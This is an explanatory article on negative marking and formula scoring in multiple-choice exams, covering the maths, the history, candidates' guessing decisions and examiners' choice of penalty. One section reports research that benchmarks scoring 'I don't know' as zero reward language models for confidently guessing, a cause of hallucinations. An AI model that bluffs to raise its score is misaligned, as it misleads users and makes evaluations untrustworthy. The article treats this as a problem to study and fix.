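# Negative marking and formula scoring in standardized tests, and what they show about grading AI

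## How penalties for wrong answers work, and why AI researchers took them up

Negative marking deducts marks for wrong answers but not for blanks. Examiners use it mostly on multiple-choice tests, where a candidate who knows nothing can still guess the right answer. Teachers and psychologists have argued about it since around 1920, and large exams have both adopted and dropped it. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often state something false with confidence when "I don't know" would have served the user better. In 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, partly blamed tests that give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". They proposed deducting marks for models' wrong answers, as some exams do for students.

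### The scoring formula

The simplest way to score a multiple-choice test is to count the right answers, which testing specialists call number-right scoring. A wrong answer and a blank both earn zero, so a candidate loses nothing by answering every question. On a test of 40 questions with four options each, someone who guesses every answer without reading the questions will get about 10 right.

Formula scoring is the version of negative marking that takes those 10 marks back. If R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong ones and C the number of options per question, the score is

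R − W/(C − 1)

and blanks do not enter into it. Frary (1988), in *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, a teaching text for people who write and score tests, traces the formula to a deliberately simple picture of the candidate, who either knows an answer or guesses at random among all the options. Say the candidate guesses on G questions. On average G/C of the guesses come out right and G(C − 1)/C come out wrong. The examiner cannot see G but can count the wrong answers, and in this picture every wrong answer is a failed guess. For every C − 1 failed guesses there should be one lucky guess hidden among the right answers. So W/(C − 1) estimates the lucky marks, and subtracting it leaves the number of answers the candidate actually knew.

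In Frary's example, someone taking a test of 50 questions with five options each gets 25 right and 12 wrong and leaves 13 blank. The formula treats the 12 wrong answers as the result of 15 blind guesses, of which the other 3 were right. It subtracts those 3 marks, so the score is 25 − 12/4 = 22.

The penalty depends on the number of options. A guide for teachers from the University of Antwerp lists a third of a mark for a four-option question, half a mark for three options and a full mark for true-false. The guide also shows that blind guessing neither helps nor hurts on average. A student who knows 20 answers out of 40 on a four-option test and leaves the rest blank scores 20. If the student guesses on the other 20, the likely result is 5 right and 15 wrong, which adds 5 marks and removes 5, so the score stays at 20.

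All of this holds only on average, and a guesser can still gain or lose marks by luck. *Procedures in employment psychology*, a handbook from 1926, warned that most people who guess their way through a true-false test will not score exactly zero, and recommended longer tests. For pure guessing on a true-false test of N questions, the typical deviation from zero is the square root of N, which is about 7 marks on a 50-question test (14 percent of the total) but 10 marks on a 100-question test (10 percent).

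The penalty can change how candidates rank only if some of them respond to it by leaving questions blank. If nobody leaves a blank, W is N − R, and the score becomes (C × R − N)/(C − 1). This is the number-right score, stretched and shifted by the same amounts for everyone, so the candidates finish in the same order as they would without the penalty.

### When an answer is worth the risk

An examiner need not stick to 1/(C − 1). Let L be the marks lost for a wrong answer, with one mark for a right answer and zero for a blank, and let p be the candidate's chance of being right. Answering then earns p − (1 − p)L on average. This is above zero when p is greater than

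L/(1 + L)

which is the break-even probability. Below it a blank is the better choice, and above it an answer is. With formula scoring L is 1/(C − 1), and putting that into the expression gives exactly 1/C, the success rate of a blind guess. That is why, as *To Guess or Not to Guess* (1993) puts it in an analysis of exam scoring as a decision problem, the expected score for a question is the same whether the candidate omits it or guesses at random.

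| Marks lost for a wrong answer (L) | Break-even probability | Where the penalty occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | Formula scoring, five options |
| 1/3 | 25% | Formula scoring, four options |
| 1 | 50% | Formula scoring, true-false questions |
| 3 | 75% | Proposals for language models |
| 9 | 90% | Proposals for language models |

Few candidates fit the formula's assumption that they either know the answer or have no idea. Most have partial knowledge of many questions, so they can rule out or doubt some options without being sure of the answer. Under formula scoring, such a candidate should guess. Frary gives the example of someone who can eliminate one wrong option on each of 15 four-option questions but has no idea which of the other three is right. Guessing gives about 5 right and 10 wrong, for a score of 5 − 10/3, which is 1⅔ marks more than leaving all 15 blank. With five options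 and two of them eliminated, guessing on 24 questions gains 4 marks.

Examiners can also set the same threshold by giving partial credit for blanks instead of deducting marks for errors. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* (Kanzow, 2023), a review that found 21 scoring rules in 258 sources, credits this variant to a 1951 text by Lindquist. A right answer earns one mark, a blank earns 1/C of a mark, and an error earns nothing. These scores are rescaled formula scores, so two candidates who answer the same way under both rules finish in the same order. Whether people do answer the same way when an error forfeits a bonus instead of losing them marks is a separate, psychological question.

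### From "do not guess" to "guess if you can rule something out"

Multiple-choice questions spread through American schools in the 1910s as a quick substitute for essays. According to Frary, many educators thought marks won by guessing were undeserved, and the scores looked too high beside those from comparable fill-in-the-blank tests. Psychologists proposed several remedies. In 1919 L. L. Thurstone suggested multiplying the number of wrong answers by whatever number, usually negative, made the total agree best with an outside measure of the ability being tested. Kanzow credits the right-minus-wrong rule for true-false tests to McCall in 1920, and the general formula with C − 1 to Holzinger in 1924. Some rival rules were much harsher. One from 1923 took off three marks for each error on a true-false question, so only a candidate more than 75 percent sure should have answered.

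*Formulas for Scoring Tests in Which the Maximum Amount of Chance Is Determined* (Miller, 1925) shows why people at the time worried about guessing. Army Alpha, the intelligence test that the US Army gave to recruits in the First World War, subtracted errors only on questions with two options. Miller calculated that pure chance would earn 25 points, enough for a grade of C−. To check, Miller answered the questions using numbers drawn from a shuffled pack of cards, and scored 27. Miller's scoring formula is equivalent to Holzinger's, although Kanzow lists it as a separate and stiffer rule. The two look different because Miller subtracts from the number of questions attempted, not from the number right.

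From the start, it was unclear whether subtracting wrong answers made tests better. Specialists judge a test by its reliability (how consistently it would rank the same people if they took it again or if the examiner split it in halves) and its validity (how well the score reflects or predicts what the test is supposed to measure). Guessing lowers reliability by adding random error to scores, so a penalty that discourages blind guessing should improve both. But the early results were mixed. *Procedures in employment psychology* reports that two pairs of researchers found right minus wrong less reliable than a plain count of right answers, while a third study found it more valid in four out of five examinations with more than 50 questions.

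For years, examiners who used the formula told candidates not to guess if they were unsure. In 1967 the psychometrician Frederick B. Davis objected that a candidate who ignored this instruction and guessed after eliminating an option would tend to outscore an equally able candidate who followed it. His replacement instructions were to answer even when unsure, especially if candidates could eliminate an option or had a hunch, and to leave a blank only where they would otherwise "guess wildly among all of the choices given". By the time Frary wrote, almost all instructions for formula-scored tests followed this approach.

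The new wording fixed the advice to candidates but not the theory behind the formula. If candidates are supposed to use partial knowledge, a wrong answer is no longer good evidence of a blind guess. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called the assumption that people either know or guess at random "usually totally implausible", though Lord defended the formula on a different assumption. Frary considered the old name, "correction for guessing", a misnomer for the same reason, since the corrected score is not what a candidate would have earned if guessing were impossible. The break-even probability does not depend on any theory of how wrong answers come about, because it follows from the marking rule alone.

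### The exam analogy in AI

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that AI developers use to score and compare models. A training reward is a number that a training program assigns to a model's output. The program then adjusts the model to make outputs with high rewards more likely.

Most benchmarks use number-right scoring, which they call accuracy. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark each response simply right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". They compare the models to students, who guess on multiple-choice exams and bluff on written ones when they are unsure. If an abstention (saying "I don't know" or declining to answer) and an error both earn zero, any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. So of two models with identical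 knowledge, the one that always guesses will outscore the one that admits uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues add that people learn outside school that bluffing has consequences, while models mostly face tests that reward it.

Guessing undoubtedly raises accuracy. The further claim that benchmarks help hallucinations (plausible falsehoods) persist rests on how companies behave. Developers choose training data, methods and finished models partly by their benchmark scores, so a technique that makes a model more careful can appear to make it worse. The 2025 paper argues for this link but does not measure it. OpenAI concedes in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

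The post does have a striking pair of numbers. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, the older model o4-mini answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent wrongly, and abstained on 1 percent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and abstained on 52 percent. Accuracy puts the older model first, though it made almost three times as many errors. With one mark off for each error the newer model would score −4 per hundred questions and the older one −51. In fact any penalty above about 0.04 of a mark reverses the order. (Neither figure shows how the models would have answered had they known of a penalty.)

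Kalai and colleagues cite as precedents several exams that use or have used negative marking: the Indian entrance exams JEE, NEET and GATE, the contests of the Mathematical Association of America, which give partial credit for blanks, and, in earlier years, the SAT, AP and GRE tests in the United States. They mainly take from these exams the practice of telling candidates the rule. They propose adding a sentence to each benchmark question that tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because an error loses t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" earns zero. This reverses the break-even formula, since the examiner picks the threshold first and calculates the penalty from it. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and 0.9 gives 9. (For 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.) They also want the sentence added to the benchmarks that developers already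 compete on, since a separate test for hallucination is easy to ignore. In a 2026 *Nature* article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues call a question that states its own scoring in this way an "open rubric" and report a first experiment with four models.

Other researchers have used the exam formula unchanged. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) applies the penalty of 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of options, to 31 models on three multiple-choice benchmarks, as one of six scoring schemes from education. The thresholds that Kalai and colleagues suggest depart further from exam practice than the analogy implies. Under formula scoring on a four-option test, anyone with a better than 25 percent chance of being right should answer, and modern instructions encourage guessing on a hunch. Under a threshold of 0.9, a model should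 not answer even when it is 85 percent likely to be right. Many questions people ask chatbots also have no list of options. For a guess at a stranger's birthday, with 365 possible dates, the classical penalty would be 1/364 of a mark, which would deter almost no one who had even a slight idea of the answer.

High thresholds also require test-takers to judge their own accuracy more precisely. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated person or model is 80 percent confident in each of a set of answers, about 80 percent of them are correct. On a formula-scored exam, a candidate who can eliminate an option need not know the exact odds, because any real advantage over chance makes answering worthwhile. But at a penalty of 9, a model that is 95 percent confident and right only 80 percent of the time will answer, and will lose an average of one point per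 question. Kalai and colleagues suggest checking for miscalibration without asking a model to state its confidence, by setting questions under several thresholds and comparing its rates of right and wrong answers at each.

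## Theory of the test-taker: when to answer and when to leave a blank

Under formula scoring, a candidate who wants the highest expected score never has a reason to leave a question blank, as David Budescu and Maya Bar-Hillel point out in *To Guess or Not to Guess*. On a four-option question, the candidate's probabilities for the options must add up to 100 percent, so the likeliest option has at least a 25 percent chance of being right. The break-even probability is also 25 percent, so answering is never worse than leaving a blank, and it is better whenever some options look likelier than others.

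Eliminating one of the four options makes a guess among the rest worth a ninth of a mark on average (1/3 − 2/3 × 1/3), and eliminating two makes it worth a third of a mark.

The penalty for wrong answers can deter only people who misunderstand the rule, misjudge their chances, dislike risk or losses, or want something other than the highest average score. Budescu and Bar-Hillel argue that it is very hard to write adequate instructions for such people. Even the standard advice to answer when they have partial knowledge can be wrong for some of them, though it usually helps.

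### Risk aversion and loss aversion

Economists describe risk aversion by assuming that each extra mark is worth less to the candidate than the one before. In an extreme case, each mark is worth half as much as the previous one. This candidate needs a 34 percent chance of being right to answer a four-option question, instead of 25 percent, and so will skip a question even after eliminating one option, which raises the chance to only 33 percent.

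But if a student really valued marks this way, the tenth mark on a test would be worth 1/512 of the first, which is hard to believe. A gentler assumption is that satisfaction grows with the square root of the total score. A candidate with 16 marks then needs a 25.4 percent chance of being right to justify answering, barely above the formula's own threshold. Mild risk aversion can explain blanks on questions where candidates have no idea, because guessing gains nothing on average and even a slight dislike of risk is enough to deter them. It does not explain blanks where they can rule out an option, unless they treat each question as a separate gamble and forget that it is one of many.

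In prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, often their current position, and a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. If losing a mark weighs twice as much as gaining one, a deduction of 1/3 feels like 2/3, and the break-even probability of being right on a four-option question rises from 25 to 40 percent.

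| Options eliminated (out of four) | Chance of being right | Average marks from answering | The same, counting losses double |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0 | −0.25 |
| One | 33% | +0.11 | −0.11 |
| Two | 50% | +0.33 | +0.17 |

A candidate who gives losses twice the weight of gains answers only after eliminating two options. This assumption is more realistic than the extreme risk aversion above, so loss aversion is the more plausible reason for someone to leave a question blank despite partial knowledge.

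### Misjudged chances

Underconfidence alone does not justify a blank under formula scoring. However unsure candidates feel, they cannot consistently believe that all four options have less than a 25 percent chance of being correct. Underconfidence lowers scores when it is combined with a dislike of losses. Suppose a candidate answers only when at least 40 percent sure. On a certain kind of question, the candidate feels 35 percent sure but would be right half the time. Leaving 12 such questions blank forfeits 4 marks on average.

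Arnold, Higham and Martín-Luengo (2013), in *A Little Bias Goes a Long Way*, describe earlier classroom data from an introductory psychology course. The students answered every question but could label an answer a "guess", which protected them from the penalty. Labelling 10 percent of their answers as guesses would have given them the best scores, but they labelled 25 percent. The gap stayed almost constant over three exams, although the students got their earlier exams back with the correct answers. The exams did encourage caution, since a correct "guess" earned a small bonus and the first exam had an unusually high penalty.

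In three experiments without these complications, Arnold and colleagues calculated how many answers each participant should have withheld on a general-knowledge test. They then had participants change how many answers they withheld to match that number, without changing any of the answers. Scores rose on true-false, two-option and four-option tests. In the four-option experiment, feedback on one test also raised scores on the next.

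The same experiments are evidence against the advice to answer everything. On the true-false and two-option tests, participants scored higher at their best omission rate than they would have by answering every question. Misinformed candidates may do worse than chance on a question with a tempting wrong option. In the paper's model, one student gets half of all two-option questions right and is moderately good at telling which of their answers are correct. This student scores zero by answering everything and 23 percent by withholding the less certain half. A student who gets 85 percent right gains much less, going from 70 to about 72 percent by withholding 5 percent of answers.

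Overconfident candidates can lose marks by answering without realizing the risk. Suppose a candidate feels 40 percent sure of each answer on 15 four-option questions but gets only 3 right. With a third of a mark deducted for each wrong answer, the candidate loses one mark overall. The proof that answering never lowers the expected score uses the candidate's own probabilities, so its conclusion is only as reliable as those probabilities.

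### Pass marks

A pass mark changes the best strategy even for a perfectly calibrated, risk-neutral candidate. Suppose an exam has a pass mark of 20 and deducts a third of a mark for each error. One candidate is certain of 20 answers and can eliminate one option on each of ten other questions. Answering those ten would add 1.1 marks on average, but with a 30 percent risk of finishing below 20. If only passing matters, the candidate should leave them blank.

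Another candidate is certain of only 18 answers and has no idea about ten others. Leaving those ten blank means failing, while guessing blindly on all of them gives a 22 percent chance of passing, so this candidate should guess. That would be true even if each guess lost marks on average. With a full mark deducted for each error, guessing on two questions would lower the expected score by one mark but still give a 6 percent chance of reaching the pass mark of 20.

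Romm, Schoer and Kika (2019), in *A test taker’s gamble*, tested how people respond to such a threshold. They randomly gave 102 economics students in Johannesburg a starting score of 35, 47, 53 or 65 points and paid them one rand per point, plus a bonus of 50 rand for finishing on 50 or more. The test had ten three-option questions, with two points for a right answer and one point off for a wrong one. Nine of the questions had no correct option, so any answer was a guess. (The researchers had picked one option in advance to count as right.)

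Students who started with 53 points, and so had a bonus to protect, guessed least, on an average of 5.4 of the nine questions. Those who started with 47 guessed on 6.3, but with about 25 students in each group, this difference is not statistically reliable. Students who started with 35 guessed on 7.4 and those who started with 65 on 6.8, both reliably more than those who started with 53.

*A Test Taker's Gamble* (Kika, 2015), an earlier thesis on the same experiment, interprets the results through prospect theory, with 50 points as the reference point. The theory predicts that students above 50 will avoid risk and that students below it will gamble to escape a loss. The group that started with 65 points fits this poorly, because it guessed often. A simpler explanation is that these students could not fall below 50 whatever they did, so their bonus was safe. The value of individual points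 mattered too. Among the students who started with 65, those willing to work for a very low wage, which the researchers took as a sign of financial need, guessed on 5.5 questions, while the others guessed on 7.9.

### Penalties for errors and credit for blanks

Giving 1/C of a mark for each blank is equivalent to penalizing wrong answers only if candidates answer the same questions under both rules. *On the strategic equivalence of multiple-choice test scoring rules* (Espinosa Alejos and Gardeazabal, 2005) showed that, in theory, only risk-neutral candidates will always do so.

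The reason is that the rules put different amounts at stake. On a four-option question, the difference between a right and a wrong answer is 1⅓ marks with the penalty but only one mark with the credit. The candidate for whom each mark is worth half as much as the previous one needs a 34.2 percent chance of being right to answer under the penalty, and 31.8 percent under the credit. Eliminating one option gives a 33.3 percent chance, so this candidate leaves the question blank under the penalty and answers it under the credit.

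Espinosa Alejos and Gardeazabal also showed that examiners can modify scoring rules so that risk-averse candidates treat them alike. This works if both rules produce the same final score for every possible set of answers. For example, an examiner could give 1⅓ marks for a right answer, ⅓ for a blank and nothing for an error, then subtract ⅓ of a mark per question from everyone's total. This gives the same final scores as formula scoring, so a candidate who cares only about the final score has no reason to behave differently. In the paper's field experiment, students' decisions on multiple-choice exams differed between scoring rules, and the evidence suggested that risk aversion was the cause.

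Two scoring rules that produce the same final scores may still lead test-takers to behave differently if people react to whether the examiner describes points as gains or losses. Bereby-Meyer, Meyer and Flascher (2002) looked for such framing effects in three experiments, reported in *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests*. They described hypothetical tests with different scoring rules to first-year students in Israel and asked how certain, from 0 to 100, the students would need to be before answering. They asked some students to imagine that they expected a grade above the pass mark, and others a grade below it.

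The last experiment used a task more like a real test. Students who scored above 75 points would earn extra time on future tests in their course. The researchers told one group that earlier students had averaged above 75, and told the other group that the average was below 75. Across the experiments, students were more willing to guess when they expected a low grade or when the scoring rule made them think in terms of possible losses.

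The effect of expected grades is weak evidence for prospect theory, because anyone who expects to miss a threshold has good reason to gamble, as in the pass-mark example. The effect of the scoring rules is stronger evidence, but the rules differed in the marks they gave as well as in their wording. *Decision making under internal uncertainty*, a follow-up from the same laboratory, compared a rule that only added marks with one that only deducted them, on a test of 34 solvable and 6 unsolvable questions. People's willingness to answer differed between the two rules, even though answering everything was the best strategy under both.

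Not every test of framing has found an effect. Kika describes a 2011 field experiment by Krawczyk on a microeconomics exam, in which one group could only gain marks and the other could only lose them. The two scales differed only by a constant three points per question, and the two groups were equally likely to answer.

If loss aversion does keep people from using partial knowledge, examiners could design a scoring rule that accounts for it. In *Guessing and gambling*, Burgos (2004) used a version of prospect theory calibrated to typical preferences to look for a rule that would lead people to answer when they have partial knowledge but not when they have none. The resulting rule was very close to giving a credit of 1/C for a blank, with no penalty for errors.

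### When students refuse a good bet

Some students refuse to guess even when someone shows them the calculation. *Shut Up And Guess*, a 2009 post by the blogger Scott Alexander on the forum Less Wrong, describes university exams with 150 true-false questions each. A right answer earned one mark, a wrong answer lost half a mark, and "don't know" earned zero. The break-even point was a 33 percent chance of being right, so a blind guess, with a 50 percent chance, gained a quarter of a mark on average. Alexander explained this to about five classmates, and none changed how they answered on the next exam. One of them had marked "don't know" on thirty questions, giving up an expected 7.5 marks, or 5 percent of the total.

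Some objected because they suspected a flaw in the calculation. Others expected to get more than half of their true-false guesses wrong, or worried about getting all thirty wrong. The chance of losing any marks on thirty guesses was just over 2 percent. One friend accepted the arithmetic but said it was wrong to earn marks by luck, yet guessed freely on a later exam with eight options and no penalty.

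Alexander concluded that loss aversion had made the classmates reluctant to guess and that they had invented their reasons afterwards. The numbers are compatible with this. If losses count double, losing half a mark feels as bad as gaining a full mark feels good, so a blind guess on this exam becomes an even bet. Alexander also cites a paper on loss aversion which found that a typical person needs to be about 79 percent sure before answering on a true-false test that deducts a full mark for a wrong answer. Doubling losses alone would put the threshold at 67 percent. It is higher because, under prospect theory, people also give high probabilities too little weight.

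Several readers replied that the classmates may have been reasonable, because students don't always want the highest average score, and someone just above a pass mark can sensibly avoid extra variation. That argument is sound in general but weak here, given the 2 percent risk and the rewards for higher grades. Other readers thought the students had inferred from the penalty that guessing was socially unacceptable, and saw the free marks as a loophole. This would explain why the friend's moral objection disappeared along with the penalty, but Alexander's theory would explain it too. One reader predicted that people would guess more if the same scoring were described differently, with students starting with a block of marks, gaining half a mark for a right answer, and losing half a mark for a blank and a full mark for an error.

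Another reader regarded loss aversion as a legitimate preference and asked why examiners would want it to affect anyone's score. A similar worry led Budescu and Bar-Hillel to recommend number-right scoring. Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Attali (2004) put the case more strongly in *Scoring and Keying Multiple Choice Tests*, calling formula scoring an "irrational" practice of highly intelligent professionals because it does not eliminate lucky guesses and creates problems of its own. Number-right scoring does not eliminate lucky guesses either, but it makes answering every question the best strategy for all test-takers, bold or timid, whether they are above or below a pass mark.

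## Theory of the examiner: how large the penalty should be

Raising the penalty for wrong answers discourages blind guessing, so luck affects scores less. But it also leads cautious candidates to leave blank some questions they would probably have got right, so their scores understate what they know. Researchers have simulated candidates under different penalties to find the best balance. Two teams with similar models reached opposite conclusions, one favouring a fairly high penalty and the other no penalty.

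### Luck against caution

The earlier candidate, who can eliminate one option on each of ten four-option questions, gains an average of 1.1 marks by answering them under formula scoring. That average is a reasonable measure of what this partial knowledge is worth, but nearly one time in five, luck moves the result more than 3 marks away from it. Leaving all ten blank always adds zero, which is 1.1 marks too low.

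Statisticians often compare such errors by squaring and averaging them, which gives large errors extra weight. This mean squared error is 4.0 if the candidate answers and 1.2 if they leave blanks. So an examiner who wants accurate scores may prefer the blanks, even though the candidate loses marks by leaving them.

Espinosa Alejos and Gardeazabal (2007), in *Optimal Correction for Guessing in Multiple-Choice Tests*, studied this trade-off in a model of a whole exam. They started from item response theory, which predicts how a person will do on a question from the person's ability, θ, and the question's difficulty, b. In the simplest version of the theory, the chance of a right answer is

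1/(1 + e^−(θ − b))

Someone whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly. One unit more ability raises it to 73 percent, and one unit less lowers it to 27 percent.

The formula describes people who answer every question, so the researchers had to add a decision about whether to answer. Their simulated students respond to the scoring rule as best suits their knowledge and attitude to risk. The researchers then looked for the penalty that gave the best measurement.

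The best penalty turned out to be relatively high. It discriminated against risk-averse students, but this effect was small compared with the measurement error it prevented. The result held whether students had partial knowledge or either knew an answer or didn't. It also held with a pass mark, with several ways of rescaling the scores, and when risk aversion was related to knowledge. Karlsson and Lunander (2025) note in *Cutoff Point in Multiple Choice Examinations using Negative Marking* that the best penalty remained substantial even for students who were not entirely rational. Estimates from Turkish admission exams also support a high penalty. According to VoxEU, raising the penalty from 0.25 to 1 is similar to lengthening the exam from 45 to 70 questions.

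### Why a similar model favours no penalty

Budescu and Bo (2015), in *Analyzing Test-Taking Behavior*, also began with item response theory, but they assumed that test-takers behave as prospect theory predicts and can misjudge their chances. With these changes, every penalty did harm, even when test-takers fully understood the scoring rule. Test-takers lost more marks than they should have, especially if they were averse to risk or losses. For the examiner, a harsher penalty made scores more biased and their distribution wider and more lopsided.

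De Laet, Vanderoost and colleagues (2016) describe a model of this kind in *Assessing engineering students with multiple-choice exams*. For a four-option question, they distinguish seven states of knowledge. A student may know the answer, hesitate between it and one, two or three wrong options, or have one of three misconceptions that exclude the right answer. The student's ability determines how likely each state is. The model then calculates how attractive each possible response is, multiplying any loss by a factor λ, and the simulated student picks the most attractive one.

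Suppose an error loses a third of a mark, and a student with loss aversion λ is hesitating between the right answer and one wrong option. Answering is then worth 1/2 − λ/6, which is positive as long as λ is below 3. If the student is hesitating between the right answer and two wrong options, answering is worth 1/3 − 2λ/9, which is positive only if λ is below 1.5. Small differences in loss aversion can therefore change who answers.

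In these simulations, attitudes to risk had no effect on scores if blanks earned no more than errors. But luck then had a larger effect, especially on students of low and medium ability. So the noise that worried Espinosa Alejos and Gardeazabal and the bias that worried Budescu and Bo both appear in a single model. (It covers only one question at a time, so it cannot settle which matters more over a whole exam.)

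Loss aversion alone can't explain the opposite conclusions. *Efficient Scoring of Multiple-Choice tests* (Direr, 2025) also assumes loss-averse candidates, but finds that examiners should encourage the weakest of them to leave blanks unless the test is very long. In Direr's model, loss aversion generally makes scores more accurate, because candidates leave more blanks of their own accord and the examiner has less need to distort the marks to encourage blanks.

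Miscalibration is a more likely cause, and Karlsson and Lunander mention it when they contrast the two results. A penalty depends on candidates being able to tell which questions they can answer. If they judge this well, leaving questions blank removes mostly noise from the score, but otherwise it hides real knowledge while confident errors still count.

The two teams also put different weight on bias. In the ten-question example, blanks increase the bias from zero to 1.1 marks but reduce the mean squared error from 4.0 to 1.2, so whether they seem harmful depends on whether one looks first at bias or at total error. The wider distribution that Budescu and Bo report does not necessarily mean that the scores are less accurate. On a four-option test where everyone answers every question, formula scoring raises the variance of the scores by 78 percent just by stretching the scale, without changing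 anyone's rank.

Sočan (2015), in *Empirical Option Weights for Multiple-Choice Items*, noticed the same contradiction between the two teams. Sočan simulated a million examinees who differed in knowledge and caution, answering three-option questions with half a mark off for each error. When examinees could leave blanks, formula scores always correlated better with their true knowledge than number-right scores did, and the advantage was larger on a 50-question test than on a 15-question one.

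This supports penalties less than it seems to, because Sočan scored the same responses both ways. In a real exam with number-right scoring, candidates would have no reason to leave blanks.

### Deciding who passes

Many exams are meant to separate people who should pass from people who should fail. A score can be a poor measure of knowledge and still lead to the right decision. Suppose a true-false test has 20 questions, deducts one mark for each error and requires 13 marks to pass. A candidate who is certain of 13 answers and 80 percent sure of the other seven should leave those seven blank, because 13 marks are enough to pass and wrong answers could bring the score below that. The candidate then passes with a score that understates their knowledge, since answering everything would earn 17.2 marks on average.

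As with rankings, a penalty does not improve these decisions if nobody leaves a blank. Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification*, simulated exams with five-option questions in which every candidate answered every question. To pass candidates who know at least half the material, an examiner needs a pass mark of 60 percent with number-right scoring, 50 percent with formula scoring and 20 percent with a full-mark deduction for each error. With these pass marks, the same candidates passed and failed under all three rules. An examiner who kept the pass mark at 60 percent would in effect require candidates to know 60 percent of the material under formula scoring and 75 percent under the harsher penalty.

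Longer tests did improve the decisions. When candidates' knowledge varied evenly from none to complete, a test needed 24 questions to classify 90 percent of them correctly and 94 to classify 95 percent correctly. When most candidates were near the boundary, it needed 71 questions to reach 90 percent. A penalty can improve these results only by changing which questions people answer.

Karlsson and Lunander worked out when it does. They imagine a 20-question true-false test, drawn at random from a large bank. A candidate's knowledge, θ, is the share of the bank the candidate would get right by answering everything, and anyone with a θ above 0.75 deserves to pass. The examiner accepts a 25 percent risk of passing someone exactly on the boundary. At that risk, the better scoring rule is the one with more statistical power, meaning it passes more of the deserving candidates.

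Karlsson and Lunander's borderline candidate knows half the bank and has no idea about the rest. With number-right scoring, this candidate has a 41.5 percent chance of reaching 16 marks and a 22.5 percent chance of reaching 17, so neither pass mark gives a risk of exactly 25 percent. Karlsson and Lunander therefore have the examiner draw the pass mark at random, choosing 16 about 13 percent of the time and 17 otherwise. With a full mark deducted for each error, the draw is between 13 and 14. No real exam would do this, but it makes the comparison fair by giving both rules the same risk.

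| | Number-right scoring | One mark off for an error |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark, drawn by lot | 16 or 17 | 13 or 14 |
| Borderline candidate (θ = 0.75) reaches it | 41.5% or 22.5% | 34.3% or 24.1% |
| Better candidate (θ = 0.85) reaches it | 83.0% or 64.8% | 86.4% or 75.5% |
| Better candidate's overall chance of passing | 67.2% | 76.5% |

The better candidate in the table knows 70 percent of the bank and has no idea about the other 30 percent. Number-right scoring wrongly fails about 33 of every 100 such candidates, while negative marking wrongly fails about 24.

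The advantage is largest at a θ of about 0.875. A candidate at this level knows 75 percent of the bank and so can expect to know 15 of the 20 answers. Negative marking requires only 13 or 14 marks, so the candidate can stop there without risk. Number-right scoring requires 16 or 17, so the candidate still needs some lucky guesses.

All this assumes that the candidate is certain of some answers and ignorant of the others. If the candidate is equally confident about every question, the advantage disappears. Someone who is 85 percent sure of every answer can't pass by picking out safe questions, and will answer 19 or all 20 even with the penalty. Leaving one out can help because a candidate needs 16 right out of 19 to reach 13 marks, but 17 right out of 20. Negative marking then does slightly worse than number-right scoring, because Karlsson and Lunander set its pass marks for a candidate who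 knows half the answers outright.

### When candidates misjudge what they know

The advantage also depends on candidates knowing which answers they know. Suppose a candidate needs 14 marks to pass, feels sure or nearly sure of 14 answers, and has no idea about the other six. The candidate answers the set of questions that they think gives them the best chance of passing.

| Felt confidence in the 14 answers | Actual accuracy | Questions answered | Actual chance of passing |
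|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 14 | 100% |
| 100% | 90% | 14 | 23% |
| 95% | 100% | 14 | 100% |
| 90% | 100% | 20 | 66% |

The overconfident candidate in the second row stops at 14 answers, certain of passing, but passes only if all 14 are right. Guessing on the other six would have raised the chance of passing from 23 to 30 percent. The candidate in the last row knows all 14 answers but doubts that they will be enough, so guesses on the other six and fails a third of the time. Underconfidence leads this candidate to answer too many questions rather than too few, because the candidate is trying to reach a pass mark.

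Karlsson and Lunander found the same pattern across whole exams. When candidates were right on only 95 or 90 percent of the answers they felt certain of, the power of negative marking fell sharply for θ between 0.80 and 0.90, and number-right scoring did better. Underconfidence made no difference when candidates felt 95 percent sure of answers they knew, because they still chose the same questions to answer. When they felt only 90 percent sure, they took needless gambles, and negative marking lost most of its advantage.

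Even these results make negative marking look better than it would be in practice, because they assume that every candidate finds the best strategy, which is often hard to see. With a pass mark of 14, a candidate who is 90 percent sure of 18 answers and 55 percent sure of two should answer only the 18, for a 73.4 percent chance of passing. Answering all 20 lowers the chance to 72.7 percent, but being more cautious and answering only 16 lowers it to 51.4 percent. Karlsson and Lunander suggest that examiners who use negative marking would need to give candidates a simple rule of thumb, which nobody has yet worked out.

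### Short tests and long tests

In the ten-question example from the start of this section, leaving the questions blank gave a more accurate score than answering them. With more than 32 such questions, answering them would be more accurate. Leaving n questions blank makes the score n/9 marks too low, which is a squared error of n²/81. Answering them all gives a variance of 32n/81, which grows more slowly. On a long test, good and bad luck largely cancel out, while the bias from blanks keeps growing.

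Direr applies this reasoning to a whole population of candidates with different abilities. The examiner chooses the marks for a wrong answer and for a blank to minimize the mean squared error. On short tests, weak candidates' answers are mostly noise, so a blank should earn a small positive mark. Direr's 2020 version adds that the examiner should encourage blanks more strongly the shorter the test is. On long tests, even weak candidates' answers are informative, and blanks hide differences in partial knowledge, so a blank should lose marks.

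*How to score a multiple choice test?*, a summary of the model, reports that number-right scoring makes sense only on tests of more than about 80 questions. Formula scoring and number-right scoring are about equally accurate, since formula scoring reduces the noise from guessing but causes more omissions. Neither rule gives blank answers the optimal mark. To match the accuracy of the best rule, an examiner using either would need about 30 percent more questions, or 78 instead of 60.

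### Choosing a penalty for a purpose

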